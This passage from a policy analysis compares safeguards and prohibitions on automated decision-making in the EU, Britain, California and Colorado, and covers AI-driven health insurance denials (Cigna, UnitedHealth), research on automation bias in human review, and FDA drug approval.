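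The studies also measured outcomes that have little to do with decisions about people, and their data end too early.

| Study | Outcome | Last data |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Investment deals | April 2019 |
| Janßen and colleagues | Apps leaving and arriving | October 2019 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Cloud storage and computing | March 2020 (main sample) |
| Frey and Presidente | Profits and sales | 2020 |
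| Blind and colleagues | Sales of new products | 2020 |

In 2019 regulators had not yet fined firms over Article 22, and the SCHUFA ruling was still to come, so a firm could reasonably have carried on much as it had under the little-used 1995 rule. Even a study that perfectly isolated Article 22 in those years would have measured the effect of a ban few firms had reason to fear.

These results are therefore weak evidence that prohibitions hold back innovation. They are better evidence of what safeguards cost, since much of the compliance work is keeping records, maintaining security and employing staff to answer requests. A safeguards-based rule for automated decisions would require some of the same work.

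Another study comes closer to testing a prohibition, although it concerns tracking rather than decisions. The GDPR made it unlawful for companies to track people online unless they opted in. *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) uses data from a company that observes consumers across many travel websites. Its first version, *The Economic Consequences of Data Privacy Regulation* (2020), explains that the study compared places the GDPR covered with places it did not. The consent requirement reduced the number of consumers the company observed by 12.5%. The company could follow the remaining consumers for longer, and they were worth more to advertisers on average, which made up for some of the loss. A likely reason is that people who had previously deleted their cookies, and so looked like a series of new visitors, now opted out instead.

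The company could thus still observe about seven-eighths of the consumers it had observed before, under a prohibition that consumers could lift by consenting. Lenders could not count on a similar result. Someone booking a hotel can agree to tracking with one click and loses little by refusing, but a bank that relied on consent would probably have to keep staff to assess applicants who refused.

The SCHUFA ruling offers a better natural experiment, because it changed how Article 22 applied to credit scores and left the rest of the GDPR unchanged. Researchers could compare lenders that had relied heavily on a credit bureau's score with lenders whose staff already made a real assessment of each application, before and after December 2023. They could estimate the ban's harm from any slowdown in the first group's decisions or drop in its approvals of sound borrowers, relative to the second group,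 and the ban's benefit from any drop in wrongful refusals.

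## Rules built on safeguards in Britain, California and Colorado

Britain kept the EU's Article 22 in its own law after Brexit. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Rules in California and Colorado take effect on 1 January 2027. All three jurisdictions generally let operators use software to make consequential decisions without having to qualify for an exception or get approval. They differ in how much human involvement exempts a decision from the rules and in what the operator must do for the person affected.

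### Britain's four articles

Article 22A sets the scope but does not list what makes human involvement meaningful. Its only guidance is that anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. If a credit score settles nearly every application, that is a reason to treat the decisions as automated even when an employee signs them off. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in SCHUFA, but that ruling does not bind British courts because it came after Brexit.

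Article 22B keeps a ban on solely automated decisions that rest even partly on sensitive data. The ban does not apply if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision, not only the sensitive part. Without consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law, and the use of the data must also serve a substantial public interest. A bank or a shop could rarely show that. The article also bars solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using personal data for purposes such as preventing crime. An organisation relying on that ground does not have to weigh its interests against the person's, as it usually would, so without the bar it could make a decision with neither that check nor human involvement.

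Article 22C contains the four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March, explains them in more detail. A firm must explain the individual decision, and repeating its general privacy notice is not enough. A refused borrower might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. Spot checks do not count as human intervention, because the person affected must be able to trigger the review. The firm must respond within a month, or within three if the case is complex. The draft says that firms "must" explain the decision, but is less strict about the quality of the review, saying that they "should" train their reviewers, give them the original data and record what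 they did.

Article 22D lets a minister change much of this by regulation, subject to a vote in both Houses of Parliament. The minister can add to the four safeguards or specify how firms must provide them, but cannot amend Article 22C itself. No such limit protects the definitions, so a minister could declare that a recruiter who glances at a ranked shortlist is meaningfully involved, and every decision made that way would lose all four safeguards. The minister could also declare the opposite. This power lets the government respond to new technology without another act, but it makes people's protection depend on the judgement of whoever is minister.

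The same act has different rules for the police and the intelligence services. The police can withhold the safeguards when, for example, telling a suspect would damage an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable, whether or not the suspect asks. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if no human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so the rule does not cover a decision in which an officer could have intervened but didn't.

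### One hiring decision under the old and new British law

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 3,000 applications for 60 trainee manager jobs. Its software scores each application and rejects 2,700 before a recruiter reads any.

Under the old law, the chain needed an exception. Applicants under pressure to agree could not have consented freely, and no statute authorised the decision, so only the contract exception remained. A regulator might well have rejected the claim that software was necessary, because one recruiter could have reviewed all 3,000 forms in about seven weeks (250 hours, at five minutes per form).

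Under the new law, the chain needs no exception, but it must explain each rejection and review the cases of applicants who ask. If 5% of the 2,700 ask and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take about 68 hours. If 500 asked, or nearly one in five, the reviews would take as long as reading every form, so the chain saves time only if most rejected applicants don't ask for one.

For an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects, the main change is when a person can catch the mistake. Previously, a recruiter might have noticed it before the chain sent the rejection, although a recruiter with five minutes per form would make other mistakes. Now the applicant has to suspect an error, ask for a review and wait up to a month, or possibly longer. Article 22C does not require the chain to keep a job open in the meantime, so an applicant could win the review after all 60 jobs have been filled.

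The ban could apply again if the software uses sensitive data. If an applicant explains a two-year gap in employment by mentioning cancer treatment, and the software uses that sentence, the decision rests partly on health data. The chain would then need to get explicit consent covering the whole application, remove such details before scoring, or let a recruiter decide. If the software processes free text, the chain could easily break this rule without noticing.

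### Britain's forecast and the missing data

The British government did not expect the change to save firms much. It forecast a saving of £4.7 million a year, a fifth of what it assumed firms spent on legal advice, which implies total spending of about £23.5 million. If reading the ICO's new guidance costs each organisation £111, the cost to about 42,000 organisations would cancel out the first year's saving. The forecast is based on legal fees, so it leaves out what firms might gain by automating decisions that staff used to make, which is where the supermarket chain would save most.

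It is too early to judge the results. The new articles have applied for ten months, and the survey in which 1% of firms reported automated decisions dates from 2024, when the old law was in force. Later evidence may also be limited, because Articles 22A to 22D do not require firms to report how many people challenge a decision or how often a reviewer reverses one. The ICO's draft advises firms to monitor reversals, because frequent ones may indicate a faulty system, but the public will not see those figures unless firms publish them or the regulator collects them.

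### California lets the business choose between an opt-out and an appeal

The California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, adopted California's rules in July 2025 under a general privacy law. That law leaves out most small businesses. It covers firms with annual revenue above about $28 million, firms that handle data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, and firms that earn more than half their revenue by selling or sharing personal information (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

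California's rules apply when software makes a decision about finance, housing, education, work or healthcare without human involvement. Under the rules, a reviewer counts as involved only if they understand the output, weigh other information and have authority to change the decision. Britain leaves this test to guidance and ministers.

Before collecting the data, the business must explain in a notice how the software works, which kinds of data affect its output and how the business would decide if the person opted out. Afterwards the person can ask what output the software produced about them and how the business used it. The business must also offer either an opt-out, which sends the decision through another process, or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

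Under the opt-out, automation is lawful until the person objects, as in the reading of Article 22 that the Court of Justice rejected. Applicants can object before the decision is made, so a lender that offers the opt-out must keep enough underwriters for everyone who uses it. An appeal requires underwriters only for refused applicants who complain, so most lenders will probably choose that.

The supermarket chain would owe its rejected applicants less in California than in Britain. It can refuse them both the opt-out and the appeal if it uses the software solely to assess their ability to do the job and the software does not unlawfully discriminate. It also does not have to send them an explanation. The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted a duty to notify people of adverse decisions, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. A rejected applicant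 would have to remember the earlier notice and ask for the information.

### How scope drove California's cost forecasts

The agency's first draft, from November 2024, was much broader. It covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision as well as software that replaced one. It applied to decisions about insurance, criminal justice and essential goods, and to the profiling of employees, students, people in public places and the targets of behavioural adverts. It also required businesses to check some systems for errors and discrimination.

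The same package contained two other large requirements: regular cybersecurity audits for some businesses, and written risk assessments for businesses doing high-risk things with personal data. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, forecast that the package would cost businesses $3.5 billion in its first year. They expected lower investment to eliminate 98,000 full-time jobs that year, but expected savings from reduced cybercrime to reverse the losses later.

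In April 2025, the agency's board told its staff to narrow the rules on automated decisions, and Governor Gavin Newsom welcomed the instruction. The agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, called the result "cut to the bone", according to Privacy World (2025), a law firm's blog. The agency projected that the revised package would save businesses $2.25 billion in the first year.

| Forecast cost to businesses | First draft | Narrowed version | Change |
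|---|---|---|---|
| Whole package, first year | $3.5 billion | about $1.25 billion | −64% |
| Whole package, ten years | $9.725 billion | $4.835 billion | −50% |
| Whole package, years two to ten (by subtraction) | about $6.2 billion | about $3.6 billion | −42% |
| Automated decisions only | | | −83% |

If the 83% also refers to the first year, the rest of the package must have fallen by less than 64%, because the overall fall is a weighted average of the two. For example, if automated decisions accounted for $1.5 billion of the original $3.5 billion, that part would have fallen to about $255 million, and everything else would have fallen by about half, from $2 billion to about $1 billion.

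Even that comparison overstates the savings from the changes to the audits. The agency now phases the audits in, with the largest businesses due to finish their first by April 2028 and the smallest by April 2030. Moving an audit from the first year to the third lowers first-year costs, but the business still has to pay for it. This probably helps explain why the ten-year estimate fell by less than the first-year one.

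The agency kept the general duty to write risk assessments but shortened the list of activities that trigger one. Businesses no longer have to file a summary of each assessment. The agency also removed the earlier draft's prohibition on processing personal data when the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. The final rules only describe restricting such processing as the goal of an assessment.

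The cost of the automated-decision part fell so far mainly because the final rules cover fewer systems. The total cost is roughly the number of systems covered times the cost of the duties for each one. Suppose a bank uses ten scoring tools, and its staff make the real final decision when using eight of them. The first draft might have covered all ten, but the final version covers two. The bank's costs fall by 80% even if it spends the same amount on each covered tool. Removing duties such as checking for discrimination also reduces the cost per tool.

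If the bank refuses a customer with help from one of the other eight tools, that customer loses the right to notice, access and an appeal, and the forecasts include no value for that loss. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that the whole package will bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years, but the benefit it quantifies is reduced cybercrime, which has little to do with automated decisions. It gives no figure for preventing wrongful refusals, so cutting the protections against them appears to save money without losing any benefit.

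The statement's comparison with other options is also hard to trust. It lists a less strict package that would cost more than the final rules, at $7.8 billion, and a stricter one whose benefits, at $186 billion, would be about a third lower than those of the final rules. The agency probably designed both alternatives around the first draft and did not update them after narrowing the rules.

### Colorado's two acts

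Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The act, SB 24-205, would have required developers of "high-risk" systems and the firms that used them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithm. Governor Jared Polis signed it but warned that it created a "complex compliance regime". On 14 May 2026 he signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

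| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Risk management programme | Yes | Dropped |
| Impact assessments | Yes | Dropped |
| Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Notice that software is in use | Yes | Kept |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Kept, with a 30-day deadline |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Kept |
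| Human review on request | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The legislature dropped the duties that could reveal a pattern of discrimination and kept those that help individuals. An impact assessment might show that a hiring tool rejects applicants over 50 twice as often as younger ones, but a rejected applicant of 55 who receives an explanation learns only about their own case. Orwat and colleagues' argument that discriminatory patterns are hard for individuals to notice therefore applies more strongly to the new act. Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law still covers these decisions, but somebody has to find a pattern before they can sue over it. The new act divides liability between the developer and the firm using the tool according to fault.

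In one respect the new act is stricter than the British and Californian rules. It covers any tool whose output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so a firm cannot avoid the act just by having a recruiter make the final choice. The act also has no size threshold and applies to nonprofits. In Colorado, the supermarket chain would have to explain its rejections within 30 days even if recruiters had read every form alongside the score. Applicants could correct factual errors and ask for a review by a trained person who does not simply defer to the software. But the act requires such reviews only where "commercially reasonable", so the chain could argue that hundreds of them would cost too much.

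The act has wide exemptions. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms generally count as compliant, and most healthcare organisations have only limited duties. The act also excludes certain uses of software to prevent fraud, so a platform that suspended a driver for suspected fraud, as Uber did in Europe, might owe the driver no explanation. An older state privacy law gives people a right to opt out of profiling for many of these decisions, unless a human is sufficiently involved. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the new act does not explain how the two laws interact.

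### The fight over Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules before the act takes effect. With the draft of 11 August, the attorney general asked the public to help choose between two tests for when software influences a decision, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). A revised draft of 6 October uses one of them and keeps a presumption from earlier drafting. Software is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker looked at the output, and the decision matched it. The firm can rebut this with evidence, for instance that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

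Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A good tool and a good recruiter will often agree even if neither influences the other. Simple arithmetic supports this. If each independently reaches the right answer on 90% of yes-or-no decisions, they will agree on 82% of them, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. The presumption would then cover about four-fifths of decisions by recruiters who looked at the score and ignored it.

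The presumption is still defensible, because only the firm can know how its recruiters reached their decisions. A rejected applicant could almost never prove that a score swayed someone. A firm could protect itself with fairly little effort by having recruiters record their own assessment before they open the score. This would also make recruiters less likely to defer to the software, so the burden of proof would encourage firms to conduct better reviews.

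The Chamber also opposes a duty to name each source of personal data, such as a particular data broker or former employer, and would let firms list categories instead. Categories would be cheaper, but an applicant who learns only that the chain used "public records" cannot tell whom to ask for a correction. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general has offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that this offer is not binding. Crenshaw adds that the state has published no estimate of what the rules would cost, so the debate lacks even the imperfect figures that California had. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banks and technology companies made similar complaints about the timetable at a hearing on 26 October.

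The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, called the draft a positive step but criticized it as too lenient. Its counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let firms "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

### The xAI lawsuit

Colorado may be unable to enforce its act for some time after 1 January. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the attorney general in April 2026 over the 2024 act, claiming it violated free speech, equal protection and other constitutional rights. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side and argued that the act pressured firms to adjust their systems by race and other characteristics. The replacement act removes the duty of care that both complaints targeted, so xAI would probably have to rewrite much of its case.

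The court has not ruled on any of these claims. On 27 April it granted a pause the parties had agreed to, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The attorney general may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request from xAI for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, and its wording is not limited to violations by xAI.

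The parties have to wait for xAI to make that request. Davis Wright Tremaine read the order as setting a deadline of 11 June, 28 days after Polis signed the new act. But the order may instead give xAI 28 days from the adoption of final rules. The docket listed no request by 16 November, which fits the later deadline. If the attorney general adopted the rules on 31 December, xAI would have until 28 January to file, and the court would then need time to rule. Firms must obey the act from 1 January, but private citizens cannot sue under it, so nobody could penalise a firm for breaking it until two weeks after that ruling.

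## Automated denials of health insurance and the value of human review

The new laws in Britain, California and Colorado mostly bring in a human reviewer after someone has been refused and complains. For medical care, a growing number of American states require a clinician to be involved earlier and forbid health insurers to let software refuse treatment by itself.

American insurers use software at several stages when deciding whether to pay for care. Many treatments need prior authorization, meaning the insurer must agree to pay before the patient receives them. Software can compare the doctor's request with the insurer's criteria. After treatment, it can check whether the bill matches the diagnosis. For patients recovering in a nursing home, it can predict how many days of care they will need, and the insurer may stop paying after about that many days.

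Patients have two legal protections against a bad refusal. The older one is a safeguard, the right to appeal. The insurer must reconsider if the patient appeals, and the patient can often go on to an independent reviewer, but the refusal stands unless the patient acts. The newer protection is a narrow prohibition on refusals by software alone. Software may still approve requests, since a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money.

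### The state bans

*California SB 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, lets insurers use software to review requests, but only a licensed physician or another competent clinician may decide that care is not medically necessary. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. Wilful violations can bring significant administrative penalties, according to *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick.

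KFF Health News reports that Illinois also passed a law in 2024 and that Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a guide for the insurance industry, adds Connecticut to these states and lists more laws from 2026.

| State | In force | Main rule in the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | June 2026 | Insurers report refusals every quarter, and whether software was involved |
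| Washington | June 2026 | Only health professionals refuse care as unnecessary; insurers report AI-aided denials |
| Indiana | July 2026 | AI cannot be the sole basis for paying a claim at a lower rate |
| Iowa | July 2026 | AI cannot be the sole basis for refusing or delaying a request |
| Alabama | October 2026 | Decisions must reflect the individual patient; insurers certify this yearly |
| Colorado | January 2027 | A qualified professional reviews a denial before it goes out |
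| Georgia | January 2027 | A licensed provider reviews and approves each denial |
| Utah | January 2027 | Reviewers use independent medical judgment |
| Illinois | January 2028 | A human reviews each decision to pay a claim at a lower rate |

The strength of these laws depends on their wording. In Iowa, an insurer might argue that AI is not the "sole basis" for a refusal if a clinician has also approved it. Utah's law is harder to satisfy because the clinician's judgment must be independent of the AI's recommendation (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). Oklahoma considered a weaker bill that would require human review but not necessarily independent judgment (PYMNTS, *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*).

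The reporting requirements in Maryland and Washington may prove as useful as the bans. Maryland's insurance commissioner, for example, will see how many denials each insurer issues and can investigate a sharp increase.

These laws generally do not cover Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's Medicare insurance. Federal rules in force since 2024 impose similar duties on those plans, including a requirement that a clinician review denials.

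### What 1,000 denials show about appeals

Medicare Advantage has the best data on appeals. Its insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals appealed. The figures do not separate refusals that involved software from the rest.

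| What happened to 1,000 denials | Number |
|---|---|
| Nobody appealed | 885 |
| The insurer reversed the denial, at least in part | 93 |
| The insurer upheld the denial | 22 |

It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of all denials were wrong. But the people who appeal are not a random sample. A doctor is more likely to help with an appeal when the case is strong, and a patient is more likely to fight over chemotherapy than over a knee brace. If *u* is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, and each appeal reached the right answer, then:

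wrong denials per 1,000 = 93 + 885 × *u*

If *u* is 10%, about 18% of all denials were wrong, and if *u* is 50%, 54% were. The data are compatible with any share of wrong denials from 9% to 98%.

Even the lower figure rests on the assumption that a reversal means the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that some original requests may have lacked the required documents, so the insurer could have been right both to refuse them at first and to approve them later. The reversal rate also varies between companies, from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, and it is hard to tell whether Centene makes more mistakes or gives in more readily.

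The right of appeal corrected at most 93 denials in 1,000, and those patients had to wait for care that the insurer eventually agreed to cover. Federal rules required a clinician to review these denials before they went out. Unless most of the reversals were due to missing paperwork, the clinicians approved a fair number of mistaken denials.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, described how the insurer Cigna refused certain claims for tests and procedures that patients had already received. A system called PxDx checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna would cover the procedure. If it was not, the claim went to a Cigna doctor. The doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took only 10 seconds.

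Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of roughly 75 doctors working full time for those two months.

Cigna called ProPublica's account biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after the patient has received it. But the patient may still have to pay. One man, a physician, received a $350 bill for a blood test that had correctly diagnosed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna rejected his first appeal, saying he had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

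Internal documents show why the speed mattered. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and a doctor look at the case, can cost a few hundred dollars. At $300 each, reviewing those claims this way would have cost $5.3 million, more than twice the saving, so paying them would have been cheaper.

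Appeals would not have changed this calculation much. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. Even if every appeal had succeeded and cost $300 to handle, Cigna would have kept about $2 million of the $2.4 million. A rule that makes doctors spend real time on each refusal could therefore protect patients by making it unprofitable to refuse small claims, even if the doctors rarely disagree with the software.

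Before SB 1120, California already required a competent physician to make such decisions, and patients have sued Cigna partly under that older law. They also argue that Cigna violated its own plans, which promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge let that argument proceed, rejecting the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

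The ruling is encouraging for patients, but it came early in the case, when the judge had to accept most of the allegations as true. He also dismissed part of the case. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) found that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge the use of PxDx, because Cigna presented unrebutted evidence that it had not used the system on their claims. In its answer to the complaint (2025), Cigna denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The two sides are now preparing to argue whether the case can proceed as a class action.

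### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The suit against UnitedHealth concerns a subtler way of making human review ineffective. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint blames nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

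UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. But according to Potter, internal documents show that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Under such a target, a doctor could sign every refusal yet have almost no freedom to disagree with the prediction.

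Many news stories say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure comes from the complaint and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals and about 1.8 reversals, leaving almost no evidence about whether the other 998 denials were correct.

Better evidence of a change comes from a U.S. Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. This does not prove the tool caused the increase, since UnitedHealth may have changed other policies at the same time.

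The patients' surviving claims are for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth stated in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) required the company to hand over documents on whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' judgment, how it rewarded and disciplined staff, and what its internal AI board knew. UnitedHealth may withhold the source code and underlying data. That is probably a minor loss for the patients, since they would learn more from the incentives than from the code about whether doctors could overrule the tool.

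The case is not close to trial. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December to ask for a class action and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. The court has since issued further scheduling orders, so these dates may be pushed back.

Both cases show how an insurer could meet a rule against AI-only denials by having a licensed doctor sign each one. A regulator who inspects the file will see the signature, but needs time logs, staff targets and the rate at which each reviewer overrules the software to learn that the doctor spent 1.2 seconds on the case or faced discipline for disagreeing. The public learned these details from leaked documents and lawsuits.

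### Do people correct the machine?

Researchers have tested whether honest reviewers with enough time catch a machine's mistakes, and the results are mostly discouraging.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares 41 policies that call for human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. Green concludes that people generally cannot do what the policies expect. People struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and they both defer to bad advice and override good advice. Green also argues that the promise of oversight itself does harm, because it makes faulty systems look acceptable and shifts blame to the employee who signs off on the decision.

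The largest experiment on discrimination comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some were advised by a system that discriminated and others by one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

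This is less surprising than it sounds, because discrimination is often a pattern across many decisions, which someone looking at one application cannot see. But in later interviews participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. That is worrying for insurance, where the reviewing doctor usually works for the insurer.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) found a similar effect among 528 people who screened job candidates with a simulated AI. They chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice, but when the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

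Medical training only partly protects reviewers from following a wrong automated suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

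Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73%, while the physicians who received sound advice scored 85%. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 points.

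By contrast, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) reports a trial in which a Wisconsin court gave a judge an algorithm's risk scores in randomly chosen bail cases. The scores did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, but the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. This suggests that people are not always the less accurate part of the system, though the trial included only one judge.

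### When review works

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to bring gains when the person alone was better than the AI, and losses when the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore most useful when they know something the software does not.

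A computer fault in Pennsylvania allowed a test of this outside the laboratory. Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time the system displayed some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. Unlike Cigna's doctors, who never opened the file, the staff had grounds for doubting the score because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records.

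The order of the work matters too. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, such as having them decide before seeing it. In an experiment with 199 people, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did. The participants disliked the methods that worked best, so a company that lets its reviewers choose their own software will probably get a less effective design.

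An insurer's doctors, like the recruiters in Colorado, should therefore record their own view before they see the software's recommendation. They also need enough time to read the patient's record and must be able to approve the care without missing a target. Of the 2026 laws, Utah's comes closest to requiring this because it demands independent judgment, but independence is hard to enforce unless someone measures it.

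One way to measure it would be to plant errors, as the medical experiments did. An insurer could slip refusals it knows to be wrong into a doctor's queue and count how many the doctor stops. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 refusals the software proposes are wrong. Doctors who catch 10% of the errors let 180 wrong refusals through, while doctors who catch 70% let 60 through. Both groups would satisfy a law that requires only a clinician's review. Green proposes a more general version of this test, in which government agencies would have to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm properly before the agencies use oversight to justify adopting it.

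## Approval of medicines before sale

American drug companies have worked for decades under a rule like the one Green proposes for human oversight. A company may not sell a new medicine until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and, since 1962, that it works.

Congress tightened the rule after a near miss. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected within 60 days. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence, and each request restarted the 60-day period. Meanwhile doctors in Germany and Australia discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, where the company had only handed out samples.

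In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval of new drugs and required companies to show through controlled studies that their drugs are effective. It ended automatic approval for chemicals in 2016. Thalidomide explains the end of automatic drug approval better than it explains the effectiveness requirement, because the old law already let the FDA refuse unsafe drugs. Most of the argument since 1962 has been about whether proof of effectiveness is worth the time and money it takes.

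### Ten years from first trial to sale

After testing a drug in animals, a company sends the FDA its plan for human trials and may begin them after 30 days unless the agency stops it, as *Overview of Drug Development* explains. In phase I, the company gives the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase II, it gives the drug to up to a few hundred patients to look for signs that it works. In phase III, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then applies for approval, without which it cannot sell the drug, and pays a fee of more than $4 million. The FDA aims to decide within about a year, or eight months for drugs it gives priority.

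The industry group BIO tracked American drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. At the success rates it found, 1,000 drugs entering phase I would fare as follows.

| Stage | Drugs that reach it | Share that go further |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 1,000 | 52% |
| Phase II | 520 | 29% |
| Phase III | 150 | 58% |
| Application to the FDA | 87 | 91% |
| Approval | 79 | |

The successful drugs took 10.5 years on average. A drug's chance of getting from phase I to approval depends heavily on the disease. It is 17% for rare diseases and 5.9% for common chronic ones, according to Statista's *Probability of success for new rare disease and high prevalence disease drugs*.

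The FDA turns down few drugs. Of the 921 failures in the table, only eight come after the company has applied for approval. Companies drop the others, often because a trial shows that the drug does not work. The table leaves out drugs that companies never test because they expect the trials to cost more than the drug could earn. Nobody can count these drugs, but if the law keeps out good medicines, many of them are probably in this group.

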